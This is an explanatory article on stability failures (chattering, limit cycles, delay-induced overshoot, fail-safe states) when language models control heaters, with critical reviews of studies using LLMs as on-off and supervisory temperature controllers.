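# Stability failures when language models control physical equipment

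## How feedback loops work and how they fail

A large language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers written prompts with more text. People now connect these models to physical equipment. Software writes the latest sensor values into a prompt, the model replies with a command for a heater, fan, pump or motor, and the software repeats the process seconds or minutes later. This cycle is a feedback loop. Control engineers were studying feedback loops long before language models existed, and they understand fairly well how the loops fail. The equipment can oscillate, switch too often, run past its target because a command came late, or do something dangerous when a sensor breaks. A household thermostat can illustrate most of this.

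### A room, a heater and a thermometer

In a room with an electric heater, a thermometer (the sensor) measures the air temperature. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the requested temperature, and sends a command to the heater (the actuator). The heater warms the room, the reading changes, and the controller compares again. The room is the plant, the physical thing under control. Some textbooks count the actuator as part of the plant, but it helps to separate them because they fail in different ways. Wind, sunshine and open doors, which engineers call disturbances, also change the temperature.

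A controller that measures the temperature can correct for disturbances that a heater setting worked out in advance would miss. A textbook chapter, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, illustrates the benefit of feedback with a car's cruise control. At 65 mph with a fixed throttle, a 1% uphill slope slows the car by 5 mph. If a controller opens the throttle by ten degrees for every mph of lost speed, the same slope slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. This calculation ignores the time a real car takes to respond, and because of that delay a strong correction can arrive late and make the error worse. The chapter therefore lists feedback as a cause of instability, giving the example of a public-address system that squeals when someone turns the amplifier up too far.

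An on-off controller, or relay, can only send commands for fully on and fully off, while a graded controller can also send anything between. The simplest graded rule, proportional control, sets the heater power in proportion to the error, which is the gap between setpoint and reading. This is gentler than on-off control, but the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* points out that the temperature settles below the setpoint, because the heater runs only when there is an error. Spirax Sarco's *Basic Control Theory*, a tutorial from a maker of steam equipment, gives the example of a radiator valve that is half open when the room is at its setpoint of 18 °C and moves over its full range in 6 °C. On a colder day the room might settle at 16 °C with the valve 83% open, and it stays there as long as the cold lasts. The PID controller, the standard industrial controller, corrects this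 by also acting on the accumulated sum of past errors, and it acts on the rate of change to restrain overshoot.

### The on-off law and the memory it needs

The obvious on-off rule has one threshold: heat below 20 °C, stop above it. It works badly. At the threshold itself the smallest flicker in the reading flips the command, and Spirax Sarco's tutorial warns that a valve under such a rule could open and shut rapidly and wear out. So practical thermostats use two thresholds. For a heater, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the law is:

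- reading at or below the lower threshold: command 1
- reading at or above the upper threshold: command 0
- reading anywhere between them: repeat the last command

The range between the thresholds is called the deadband. A controller with hysteresis keeps its last command while the reading is inside the deadband. In IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), Dennis Bernstein describes a thermostat that turns a furnace on at 68 °F and off at 72 °F. At 70 °F the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the house has been warming or cooling. The word "hysteresis" comes from the Greek for lag, and the effect is often mistaken for a delay, but Bernstein explains that it remains however slowly the temperature changes.

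The temperature reading alone therefore does not determine the command, and the controller also needs to store its last command. An old thermostat stores this in the position of a switch, and a digital one stores it in a variable. A language model called afresh at each step has only its prompt. If the prompt contains only "the room is at 20 °C", the model cannot be right every time, because the correct command is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, depending on the previous command. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model acting in a changing environment has to maintain state across steps, and it lists limited memory among the weaknesses that designers must work around.

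If the software leaves the last command out of the model's input, a model that always answers "off" inside the deadband turns the control law back into a single threshold at the lower edge. A model that guesses does worse. If it is called every ten seconds and is equally likely to answer "on" or "off", the command changes on half the calls, about 180 times an hour.

An easy fix is for the prompt to include the last command, which must be the one the heater carried out. If a validator (a check on commands before they reach the actuator) rejected the model's last answer and a fallback rule acted in its place, a prompt that repeats the model's answer gives it a false record of what the heater did.

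### The failures and what they cost

Chattering is needless rapid switching of an actuator around a threshold. Sensor noise alone can cause it, and the University of Exeter's page gives this as the reason for building hysteresis into an oven thermostat. Chattering wears relays, valves and compressors and wastes energy. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, explains that a narrower deadband holds the temperature more tightly but switches the equipment more often, and that excessive cycling makes burners fail early and reduces efficiency. Google gives owners of its Nest thermostats a similar reason for letting the temperature drift a few degrees before the system starts.

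A limit cycle is a sustained oscillation that the loop itself produces and that neither dies out nor grows. The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for staff at nuclear facilities, classifies oscillations by whether they shrink, persist or grow, and regards only the shrinking kind as desirable. That standard is too strict for an on-off loop. A heater that can only be on or off has no setting that holds a room at exactly 20 °C, so the temperature must keep rising and falling, and a thermostat that keeps these swings small and slow is working as designed. The limit cycle becomes a failure when the temperature swings more than the room's contents can tolerate, or when the heater switches so rapidly that it chatters. A growing oscillation, by contrast, continues until the actuator reaches its limits or something breaks.

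Overshoot is how far the temperature travels past its target or threshold. Stored heat causes some of it. In Spirax Sarco's example, a steam coil warms a tank of water and the thermostat shuts the steam valve at 61 °C, but the coil is still full of steam, so the water keeps warming. When the water cools, it falls below the 59 °C threshold before fresh steam takes effect. Delay also causes overshoot. The Department of Energy handbook distinguishes the sluggish response of processes that store heat or resist its flow from "transportation time", during which nothing changes, for example while warm oil travels down a pipe to the thermometer. A model's inference time, the time it takes to produce an answer, is a delay of the second kind. In an office, overshoot reduces comfort and wastes fuel. On a food production line, Spirax Sarco notes, taste can depend on precise temperature, and on-off control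 may be unsuitable.

Commands can also be too coarse, which engineers call quantisation. If a room needs 37% heater power to stay at its setpoint and the controller can only send multiples of 25%, it will alternate between 25% and 50%. This causes a small limit cycle that no choice among the available commands can remove. On-off control is the extreme case, since the only commands are zero and full power.

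A feedback loop works as intended only if the reading is accurate and measures what people care about. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against a wall with the thermostat on its other side. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the heating shuts off, and the study gets cold. The chapter also repeats an old story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep "that reading" below 300°. The employee held the thermometer under a cold tap, which kept the reading below the limit while the batch overheated.

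Designers choose a fail-safe state, which is the actuator position that does the least harm when the reading or the controller is lost. For a workshop heater that position is off, but off may be harmful for a heater that protects seedlings from frost. The Department of Energy handbook covers valve actuators that air pressure closes and a spring opens, so the valve opens if the air supply is lost, as it should if it carries cooling water. Without a chosen fail-safe state, the actuator usually stays where the last command left it, which can leave a heater running unattended.

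### What a delay does to the swing

How much harm does a slow answer do? For an on-off loop the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

Suppose a room warms at 0.5 °C per minute with the heater on and cools at the same rate with it off. The heater switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, a deadband of 2 °C. With no delay, the temperature takes four minutes to rise from 19 °C to 21 °C and four to fall back, so a full cycle takes eight minutes.

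Now let four minutes pass between a reading and its effect on the room. The temperature reaches 21 °C and the controller's answer is "off", but the heater runs on for four more minutes and the room gets to 23 °C. On the way down it passes 19 °C, and by the time the heat arrives it has fallen to 17 °C. In general:

swing = deadband + (heating rate + cooling rate) × delay

The temperature in this room swings by 2 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 6 °C. At 0.5 °C per minute, it takes 12 minutes to rise and 12 to fall, so the cycle lasts 24 minutes.

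Removing the deadband reduces the swing to 4 °C and the cycle to 16 minutes. Huba and Ťapák (2010) derive this case in *Relay Identification by Analyzing Nonsymmetrical Oscillations for Single Integrator with Time Delay*. The temperature overshoots on each side by its rate of change times the delay, and if it rises and falls at the same rate, the cycle lasts four times the delay. Their purpose was to calculate the delay from the oscillation. They made a small laboratory rig oscillate under a relay, measured the oscillation in its lamp's brightness, and calculated a delay of between 0.16 and 0.44 seconds, depending on the operating point.

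In theory, with no delay either, the swing disappears and the switching becomes infinitely fast. In a real room, sensor noise and the interval between readings determine how fast the relay switches, and it chatters.

| Deadband | Delay | Swing | Length of one cycle | Switches per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | none | 2 °C | 8 minutes | 15 |
| 2 °C | 4 minutes | 6 °C | 24 minutes | 5 |
| none | 4 minutes | 4 °C | 16 minutes | 7.5 |
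| none | none | near zero | as short as the equipment allows | no fixed limit |

Delay makes an on-off loop switch less often but widens the temperature swing. A log with few switches looks stable, but it may come from a slow loop that lets the room temperature drift across a six-degree range. Judging such a loop therefore requires the temperature record as well as the switch count. *New Strategies for the Control of Electroheat Processes*, a 1970 thesis on industrial electric heating, noted both long cycles and large temperature oscillations in on-off systems with large delays.

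Equal heating and cooling rates are a simplification that real rooms rarely match. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues write out the usual simple heat balance for a room, in which the rate of temperature change depends on the heat leaking through the walls, the heat from people and sunshine, and the heater. Only the heater's contribution changes when it switches on or off, so the heating and cooling rates add up to the heater's power divided by the room's capacity to store heat, whatever the weather. The extra swing depends on that sum and on the delay, so an oversized heater makes the swing from a slow controller larger. The weather affects how far the temperature overshoots on each side of the deadband. On a mild day the same room might warm at 0.8 °C per minute and cool at 0.2. The swing is still 6 °C, but the temperature now runs from 18.2 to 24.2 °C and averages 21.2 °C, more than a degree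 above the middle of the deadband. This rise in the average wastes heat and is due entirely to the delay.

The delay includes the wait for the next reading as well as the inference time. Suppose the software reads the thermometer once a minute and the model takes 30 seconds to answer. If the temperature crosses a threshold just after a reading, almost a minute passes before the next reading, and the command comes 30 seconds after that. In the first room, the worst swing grows from 2 °C to 3.5 °C. Two thirds of that growth comes from the reading interval, so more frequent readings would help more here than a faster model.

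### Three places for a language model

How much these failures matter depends on the model's place in the control system. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey language models in networked and physical systems. They group the published work by the model's role and argue that guarantees get weaker the more closely the model is tied to the fast loop.

In direct control, the model's output is the actuator command. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, the models receive a description of the task in ordinary language and answer with commands for a heater and a fan. Every second of inference adds a second of delay, and every odd answer reaches the equipment unless other software stops it. Du and Chan see only rare uses for text models in direct control, on slow plants that tolerate the delay, and mostly to test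 what the models can do unaided.

In supervisory control, the model changes setpoints or settings and a conventional controller moves the actuator. *ThermoLLM* (2026) works this way in a simulated building. Every 15 minutes, the model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones over the next 75 minutes. The software applies only the first 15 minutes of each plan before requesting a new one. If the model's answer is invalid, a fixed rule takes over for that step without a retry. A model that takes 30 seconds to answer does little harm in this scheme, because the conventional controller keeps working in the meantime. Li, Vaccarella and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* that a model inside the loop limits how quickly the whole system can respond. In their simulated network of computers, they run the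 model once per written instruction and leave the second-by-second decisions to a deterministic program.

Supervisory control still has a slower, outer feedback loop. If the model raises the setpoint because the room is cold, then raises it again fifteen minutes later because the room has not yet reached the first setpoint, the setpoint itself can begin to oscillate. Du and Chan note that hardly anyone has analysed stability when a model switches a controller between modes.

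The model can also write the controller's code or choose its settings in advance, and then not run while the equipment operates. Inference time then adds no delay to the loop, and engineers can inspect and test the program before connecting it to anything. Du and Chan find the strongest guarantees in this arrangement, provided that someone does these checks. A mistake in the code will repeat at every step, but because it is always the same mistake, a test can find it.

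### Model faults as network faults

When a controller and its plant communicate over a network, messages arrive late, get lost or lose precision, and engineers have decades of methods for dealing with this. Du and Chan propose to apply these methods to language models. They treat inference time as a network delay and a call that fails or times out as a lost packet. They treat the model's output as quantised, because it is made of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) and can only take certain values. A plausible but wrong answer is, in their scheme, a disturbance like a gust of wind, except that it enters through the controller. A provider's limit on the number of calls resembles limited bandwidth.

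This translation usefully turns vague worries about unreliable models into quantities one can calculate with, such as the four minutes above. But Du and Chan build it for supervisory control, and parts of it fit direct control less well.

When a packet is lost, their model keeps the previous settings in force until the next successful call. If those settings are a room's setpoint, a twenty-minute outage goes unnoticed, but if the previous output was the command "heater on", the same outage warms the example room by 10 °C. In direct control, the software therefore needs a limit on how long it holds an old command before it moves to the fail-safe state.

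The treatment of wrong answers has a similar gap. Du and Chan assume that large errors are improbable and that a sound inner controller compensates for the rest. A thermostat, for example, compensates for an open door by turning on the heater when the temperature reading falls. When the model controls the heater directly, there is no inner controller, so only the model's next answer can correct a wrong one. If the model misreads the same kind of situation in the same way each time, the errors all push the temperature in one direction, and it can drift a long way even though no single command does more than turn the heater on.

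The remaining difference is randomness, which doesn't fit easily into the network picture. Du and Chan treat it separately, noting that identical prompts can produce different outputs. A thermostat given the same reading and the same last command always does the same thing. A language model's inference time varies from call to call, so the delay varies too, and the slowest calls determine the worst swing. The model's commands also vary, and in an on-off loop a stray command has a lasting effect because it becomes the "last command" that the law then repeats. If the example room has no delay and the model is called every ten seconds, breaking the hold rule in one answer out of twenty adds about 18 unwanted switches an hour to the 15 the heater needs.

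## An oven thermostat written in plain English

*Natural-Language Relay Control for a SISO Thermal Plant* (Rojas-Ordoñez, Segura and colleagues, 2025) tests direct control in about its simplest form. A language model switches the heater of a simulated single-input, single-output (SISO) oven to keep it within 10 °C of 150 °C. The researchers gave the model the complete on-off law as English instructions, including the rule to hold the last command, and removed as much randomness from its answers as they could. They compared the model with a conventional relay that follows the same law in code.

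### The oven

The oven is a first-order system, which means that one number, its temperature, describes its whole state. At each step the simulation computes the next temperature from the present one:

T[k+1] = a·T[k] + b·u[k]

Here T[k] is the temperature at step k and u[k] is the command, 1 for on and 0 for off. The parameter a, a little below 1, is the share of the temperature that remains at the next step. It equals e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the length of a step and τ is the oven's time constant, a measure of how slowly it responds. The parameter b is the temperature rise from one step of heating.

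If the heater stays on, the temperature climbs towards b/(1−a). That limit must be above 160 °C, or the oven would never reach the threshold at which the heater switches off. For example, if a = 0.98 and b = 6, an oven at 150 °C goes to 153 °C in one step with the heater on and to 147 °C with it off. If the heater never switched off, the temperature would climb towards 300 °C.

The simulated oven is easier to control than a real one. Its temperature starts to fall in the first step after the heater switches off, with no overshoot from stored heat. It also doesn't cool while the model computes, so a slow answer doesn't make control worse.

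The experiment does include one delay. The prompt contains the reading from the previous step, so every command is one step late. The coded relay gets the same late reading, which makes the comparison fair. But any harm from the delay affects both controllers equally, so it cannot appear as a difference between them.

### From an English rule to a 0 or a 1

An operator might say to heat if it's too cold, stop if it's too hot, and "otherwise, keep the last action". Rojas-Ordoñez and colleagues start from a sentence like this and replace the vague parts with numbers. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with every request, they tell the model to switch on at the lower threshold of 140 °C, switch off at the upper threshold of 160 °C, and repeat the previous command in between. At every step, the software rebuilds a short second prompt with the latest available temperature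 and the previous command, so the model doesn't have to keep track of either.

The model runs on an ordinary desktop processor through Ollama, a program for running open models locally. The paper gives Meta's Llama 3 family as its example. The software limits the model to one token and always picks the most probable one (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

A validator then checks whether the answer is exactly "0" or "1". If it isn't, the software sends the same prompt again. The paper recommends allowing two or three retries. If those fail too, the coded relay supplies the command for that step.

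These layers give limited protection. The validator checks only the form of the answer, so a "0" at 120 °C would pass and the cold oven would get colder. With greedy decoding, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a retry will repeat a malformed answer. Retries help if the fault lay elsewhere, for example in the connection to the program that runs the model. The fallback is sound, but it is the same code that the model is supposed to replace. None of this mattered in the main run, because the model gave a valid answer at every step.

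### Why the prompt without hysteresis switched more

The model switched the heater 20 times in the main run, as did the coded relay. When the authors added random (Gaussian) noise to the readings, the count rose to 21. They then replaced the instructions with two rules with a single threshold: "If temperature is below 150, set u to 1", and at 150 or above, set it to 0. The count rose to 58, and the share of steps that the oven spent between 140 and 160 °C rose from 70% to 92%.

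The rule that wears out the heater also keeps the temperature closer to target. We can see why in the illustrative oven, which gains or loses about 3 °C per step near 150 °C. For simplicity, we treat the change as exactly 3 °C.

Under the two-threshold rule, when the temperature reaches 161 °C, the command is still based on the previous reading of 158 °C. The heater therefore stays on, and the oven reaches 164 °C before it starts to cool. For the same reason, it then falls to 137 °C before it heats up again. The heater switches twice in each 18-step cycle, and the temperature is outside the band for four of those steps. Any relay that switches only at the edge of the band will spend some time outside it.

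With the single threshold, the heater switches off soon after the oven passes 150 °C and on again soon after it falls back below it. The temperature stays between 146 and 155 °C and never comes near the edges. But a cycle takes six steps instead of 18, so the heater switches three times as often.

| Rule in the prompt | Illustrative oven: steps per switch | Illustrative oven: time outside the band | Experiment: switches | Experiment: time inside the band |
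|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds, hold in between | 9 | 22% | 20 | 70% |
| One threshold at 150 °C | 3 | none | 58 | 92% |

The invented numbers are close to the measured ones. In the experiment, the switch count rose by a factor of 2.9 and the time inside the band rose by 22 percentage points. The remaining 8% of the time outside the band is presumably the warm-up, which happens under both rules.

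The paper variously calls the gain in band time slight and negligible, which understates it. If the oven held something that spoils outside the band, 92% would be a good reason to accept more switching. The paper's argument about the heater is stronger. A mechanical relay wears out after a limited number of operations, and at this rate it would reach that limit in about a third of the time. A solid-state relay, which has no moving contacts, would tolerate the faster switching much better. The drawback of the deadband is the temperature swing, which Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues put at 1.1 °C or more in most rooms with on-off control of the air supply.

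The noise result also follows from the control law. A noisy sensor can trigger a switch a step or two early, but a reading would have to be wrong by about 20 °C, the width of the deadband, to reverse it immediately. The authors credit the "natural-language hysteresis logic" with filtering the noise, but the coded version filters it in the same way. The model contributed by continuing to apply the rule correctly when the readings fluctuated.

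The heater chattered in this experiment because the prompt gave the model a bad rule for controlling it. The model followed that rule, and a coded relay with the same single threshold would have chattered too.

### How much the match proves

In a 1,000-step simulation that the paper also reports, the temperature followed the same regular sawtooth throughout. The noise test and the single-threshold test come from a separate set of runs, with the 20-switch run as their baseline. The illustrative oven would make 20 switches in 180 steps and more than a hundred in 1,000, so the counts of 20, 21 and 58 are probably not totals for the long simulation.

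Rojas-Ordoñez and colleagues take the long run as evidence against drift, but the model starts afresh at every call and keeps only the previous command, so drift has nowhere to build up. Without noise, the oven also repeats nearly the same cycle, so the model keeps answering nearly the same questions. In the illustrative oven there would be only 18. A thousand correct answers to these repeated questions are weaker evidence than a thousand correct answers to different readings would be. How many error-free steps are needed before calling a controller reliable is a separate question.

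Repeating the noise-free run would not help much either, because greedy decoding should produce the same run again. It would be more informative to test other thresholds, starting temperatures and models, and an oven with a slower heating element. The authors call for many more runs with different noise and plant parameters. They expect agreement to stay high for ovens with other parameters, mostly on the argument that the rule stays the same.

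The paper is also inconsistent about its main result. It reports in one place that the model and the relay agreed on 100% of steps, with no invalid answers, and elsewhere that they agreed on "most steps". It attributes the few mismatches to moments when the validator rejected an answer and the fallback took over. That can't be right, because the fallback applies the same rule as the relay, so the two should agree on those steps. The conflicting passages may be left over from an earlier draft, since the journal received the paper in October 2025 and a revised version in December. The equal switch counts are consistent with perfect agreement, but also with a few commands coming a step early or late.

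We can't expect perfect agreement from every small model. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex rule of the same kind on a simulated room. The controller has five commands, from strong cooling to strong heating. When the temperature is inside the target band, the controller must keep heating or cooling, whichever it was already doing.

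Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched this rule on only 39.5% of steps, even though the software sent it a hint after each wrong answer. Training that rewarded correct commands raised the figure to 91.5%. The training also specifically penalized stopping early inside the band, so the researchers evidently thought a model might break the hold rule. In a separate comparison on 1,500 samples, the trained model matched the rule 96.67% of the time, compared with 93.07% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 98.47% for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model.

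The rule is harder than the oven's, and all the models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. They matter to anyone who wants to run a small model on a cheap local computer, the setting both studies are meant for.

Wang and colleagues also found that a controller can keep the temperature in range while often breaking its rule. When they changed the letter for heating power in the commands from Q to F, agreement with the rule fell to 74.1%, but the room stayed in its target range on 95% of steps. Many wrong commands have little effect when a room's temperature changes slowly. A good temperature record is therefore weak evidence that a controller follows its rule, and with a heater, the violations may show up as extra switching.

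### A model told only to hold 150 °C

In both versions of the oven prompt, the authors made the control engineer's decision for the model, specifying hysteresis in one and a single threshold in the other. They did not try simply telling the model to keep the oven at 150 °C, which is the instruction a person without training in control would most likely give. Their tests therefore don't show whether a model would add a deadband by itself.

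The single-threshold run can't settle this question, because its two rules covered every possible temperature and the model would have had to disobey them to hold its last command. The paper describes a change only to the system prompt, so the model apparently still saw its previous command but didn't use it.

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* comes closer. Its prompt asks five models to bring the temperature of a small box to a setpoint, using a heater adjustable in steps of 5% and a fan that is only on or off. The prompt has no rule for when to switch the fan. The two smallest models failed to hold the setpoint. The best model, Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters, kept the temperature within 0.086 °C of the setpoint on average, though it often went slightly above and below.

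In that study, when the box was almost exactly at its setpoint, GPT-4o lowered the heater to 0.50 and cited its previous value of 0.70 as the starting point. So a model can take its last command into account without being told to, though this falls short of hysteresis. The prompt also advised smaller control values near the setpoint, which works for an adjustable heater but not for a relay. The study measured how long the heater and fan ran, not how often they switched.

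A direct test would be easy to run. An experimenter would give the model the oven, the previous command and the choice of 0 or 1, tell it only to hold 150 °C, and count the switches. They would then repeat the run with a sentence added to the prompt saying that every switch wears out the relay.

The second run matters because chattering in the first would be hard to blame on the model. A request to hold 150 °C doesn't mention that switching causes wear, and judged only on holding that temperature, the single threshold is the better controller. If a model was told about the wear and still switched every few steps, the mistake would be the model's.

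### Three lines of code

*03.03 Relay Control*, a set of university course notes, gives the whole on-off law as one formula with three cases. The formula takes about three lines of code, which run in well under a millisecond on the cheapest processor and never need a validator. A language model can at best equal that code in this experiment, which raises the question of why anyone would use one.

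Rojas-Ordoñez and colleagues answer that people can read and edit the rule. An operator who doesn't program could look at the prompt, see why the heater is on and change the behaviour in ordinary words, such as "make the controller less sensitive", which should widen the deadband. They consider the approach mainly useful for teaching, quick prototypes and low-risk equipment, and suggest supervisory control instead for faster plants.

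Readable rules are an advantage over code that only its programmer understands, but they don't require a language model in the loop. ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, a page of documentation for home-automation software, shows a thermostat as a short text file of named settings, which an operator can also edit. One line sets the low target to 20 °C. Two others keep the heater on for at least 300 seconds once it starts and off for at least 300 seconds once it stops, which limits it to 12 switches an hour whatever the sensor reads.

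The authors' example also weakens the case for their method. They argue that the prompt works because it has exact numbers where an operator would use vague words, but "less sensitive" is vague. A person or a model has to turn it into thresholds of, say, 135 and 165 °C. An operator who does this could just as easily change two numbers in a settings file. If a model does it, one call is enough, and the coded relay can use the new thresholds from then on. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a project log about heating a room, describes this division of work, with a coded thermostat that acts every 30 seconds and a Claude model that reviews its settings every 15 minutes.

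The case for using a model at every step would be stronger if the rule depended on things that are hard to put into numbers, such as an operator's note that the oven door seals badly today. The rule in the oven experiment used only a temperature and the previous command. The experiment also had no operators, so nobody edited the prompt during a run, and it did not measure whether people without programming experience make fewer mistakes with an English rule than with a settings file.

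## Laboratory heaters run by GPT models

The simulated oven paused while the model computed, so slow answers could do no harm, but a real heater keeps heating. In two earlier studies, Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London connected language models to real heaters. In the first, the model that controlled its heater worst almost always gave the right command.

### A heater, a checker and a second attempt

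The first study, *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, November 2024), tested four OpenAI models that are now outdated (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4). Each model ran a small heater for 40 minutes using on-off control with a 2 °C deadband. It was to switch the heater on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C.

The heater is part of the Temperature Control Lab (TCLab), a teaching kit built around an Arduino microcontroller board. A transistor serves as the heater, and APMonitor's *TCLab Heater Actuators*, a page of course material for the kit, lists its maximum output as about 1 watt. The kit has no active cooling, so when the heater is off, the temperature falls only as fast as heat escapes into the room.

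Three agents, each a language model with its own instructions, controlled the heater. The operator agent received the temperature, the thresholds and the heater's current state, and output 1 or 0. The validator agent checked this output against the control rule. If the validator rejected it, a reprompter agent revised the output and the validator checked it again. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and the heater kept following the previous command until the agents had finished.

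| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 60.04% | 72.49% | 99.63% | 93.75% |
| Correct after re-asking | 85.34% | 89.97% | 99.81% | 96.09% |
| Decisions in 40 minutes | 423 | 349 | 554 | 128 |
| Seconds per decision | 5.7 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 18.8 |
| Average deviation from 26 °C | 0.832 °C | 0.077 °C | 0.582 °C | 1.469 °C |
| Time above 27 °C | 949 s | 499 s | 888 s | 1,163 s |
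| Time below 25 °C | 0 s | 432 s | 286 s | 173 s |
| Total time outside the range | 949 s | 931 s | 1,174 s | 1,336 s |

The paper lists 394 decisions for GPT-4o mini, but its percentages only fit a total of 349, so two digits were probably swapped. Two other counts also seem to be in each other's rows. The validator must have rejected 96 answers, of which re-asking corrected 61.

GPT-3.5 gained the most from re-asking, and Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that checking can bring weaker models close to the accuracy of stronger ones. This is less impressive for a heater with only two commands, because software that rejects one could send the other without asking the model again. Even with re-asking, GPT-3.5 ended up with the wrong command after 62 of its 169 rejected answers, and GPT-4o mini after 35 of 96.

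A checker that can reliably identify the right command can also supply it. In the later room simulation by Wang and colleagues, a team that includes both Imperial researchers, a coded version of the control rule checks the model's commands. If the model's command still differs from the code's after a set number of attempts, the software uses the code's command.

The prompt may have caused some of the errors. Its first rule is to heat until the temperature reaches 27 °C. Read alone, that rule means turning the heater on at 26 °C, even when the heater is cooling down and should stay off. Only the third rule, to wait until the temperature drops below 25 °C, prevents this. The oven prompt avoided the problem with an explicit instruction to repeat the last command.

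GPT-3.5's run is consistent with this misreading because the temperature never fell below 25 °C. But the paper doesn't show at which temperatures the errors occurred. It also doesn't report how often the heater switched on and off, so we can't tell whether it chattered.

### Accurate decisions, poor control

GPT-4 gave the right command 96% of the time but controlled the heater worst. The heater's temperature was outside the range for more than half of the 2,400 seconds. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds between decisions, compared with four to seven for the other models, and the heater kept following the old command until the next one arrived. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute the poor control to this delay and to leftover heat, which keeps raising the temperature after the heater switches off. Yet they also call the differences in decision rate "of lesser importance for this application", which is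 hard to reconcile with GPT-4's result.

The accuracy score does not detect the problem because it compares each command with the temperature reading in the prompt. GPT-4's commands reached the heater up to 19 seconds after that reading was taken. A model can therefore answer every prompt correctly and still send the wrong command for the heater's current temperature.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues note that a model's size and type determine both its capabilities and its speed. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-4o mini but took almost three times as long per decision.

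The paper ranks GPT-4o mini as the best controller because of its reported average deviation of 0.077 °C from the middle of the range, 26 °C. That figure can't be the average distance from 26 °C. The temperature was outside the range, and so at least 1 °C from the middle, for 931 seconds of the 2,400-second run. Even if it had been exactly 26 °C the rest of the time, the average distance would be at least 931 / 2,400, or about 0.39 °C.

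The average must therefore be signed, so that errors above and below cancel. This makes GPT-4o mini look more accurate than it was, because its heater was too hot for 499 seconds and too cold for 432. If the other figures are signed too, they only show how far each run's mean temperature was above 26 °C. In that case, GPT-4's mean would be about 27.5 °C, above the point where the heater should switch off.

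Time outside the range is a better measure, though it doesn't show how far the temperature strayed. GPT-4o mini spent only 18 seconds less outside the range than GPT-3.5. The paper reports one run per model, so a warmer room or a different starting temperature could easily reverse that order.

GPT-4o did worse than these two weaker models even though it was the fastest of the four, so delay can't explain the difference. It was right 99.8% of the time, but the temperature was still out of range for 1,174 seconds. The temperature was above 27 °C for less time than with GPT-3.5, but the total was higher because it was also below 25 °C for 286 seconds. The rule itself causes some of the time below 25 °C, as with the oven. GPT-3.5 may have avoided this by wrongly switching the heater on early.

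### How much the heater itself contributed

Vyas and Mercangöz did not run a coded relay on the same heater, so their data can't show how much of these excursions came from the models and how much from the heater. Code for such a relay, which makes a decision every second, was available for this kit in the course notes *03.03 Relay Control*.

Measurements of the kit allow a rough estimate of what a relay would have done. In *An APMonitor Temperature Lab PID Control Experiment for Undergraduate Students*, Oliveira and Hedengren describe a class exercise in which students turn on a heater and fit a simple model to the temperature curve. For the basic kit, the temperature does not respond for the first 16.3 seconds (the dead time), then approaches its final value with a time constant of 131 seconds. Each extra percent of heater power raises the final temperature by 0.35 °C.

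The estimate also requires the heater's power and the room temperature, which the Imperial paper doesn't give. If the heater ran at 50% power in a room at 23 °C and never switched off, it would approach 23 + 0.35 × 50 = 40.5 °C.

If a coded relay switches the heater off the instant the reading passes 27 °C, the temperature keeps rising for 16.3 seconds because of the dead time, to 28.6 °C. It then cools slowly, because it is only a few degrees above room temperature, taking 44 seconds to get back to 27 °C and another 91 to reach 25 °C. The relay switches the heater on at once, but the temperature falls a little further before the heat arrives. A full cycle takes 187 seconds, and the temperature is outside the range for 78 of them, or 42% of the time.

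A language model adds its own delay. After the temperature crosses a threshold, it takes on average half the interval between readings to get the next reading, and another full interval to get the model's answer. Together these add about 6.5 seconds for GPT-4o and 28 seconds for GPT-4.

| Controller | Calculated peak | Calculated time outside the range | Measured time outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
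| Coded relay, instant decisions | 28.6 °C | 42% | not run |
| Perfect decisions at GPT-4o's speed | 29.2 °C | 49% | 49% |
| Perfect decisions at GPT-4's speed | 30.9 °C | 63% | 56% |

The exact match for GPT-4o is partly luck, because the power and room temperature are guesses. With full power and a room at 20 °C, even the coded relay would be outside the range 62% of the time. Under either set of assumptions, the heater and the rule could account for most of GPT-4o's time outside the range, and the model for only a small part. GPT-4's slower decisions add considerably more time outside the range.

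The easiest improvement would have been to lower the heater's power. According to the course notes, the kit's heater is too powerful for holding 40 °C, and students can try a lower maximum. Holding 26 °C in the example room takes only about 9% power. With the "on" setting at 20% instead of 50%, the coded relay would overshoot by 0.4 °C instead of 1.6 °C, and a slow model would also do less harm.

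### Two heaters and a fan

By July 2025, the researchers had moved from switching a heater on and off to adjusting its power. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used two heaters on separate kits, with a fan constantly cooling one of them to imitate a fault. The model had to hold the heaters' average temperature at a setpoint by choosing a power between 0 and 0.3 W for each. It planned for each pair of powers to run for 30 seconds.

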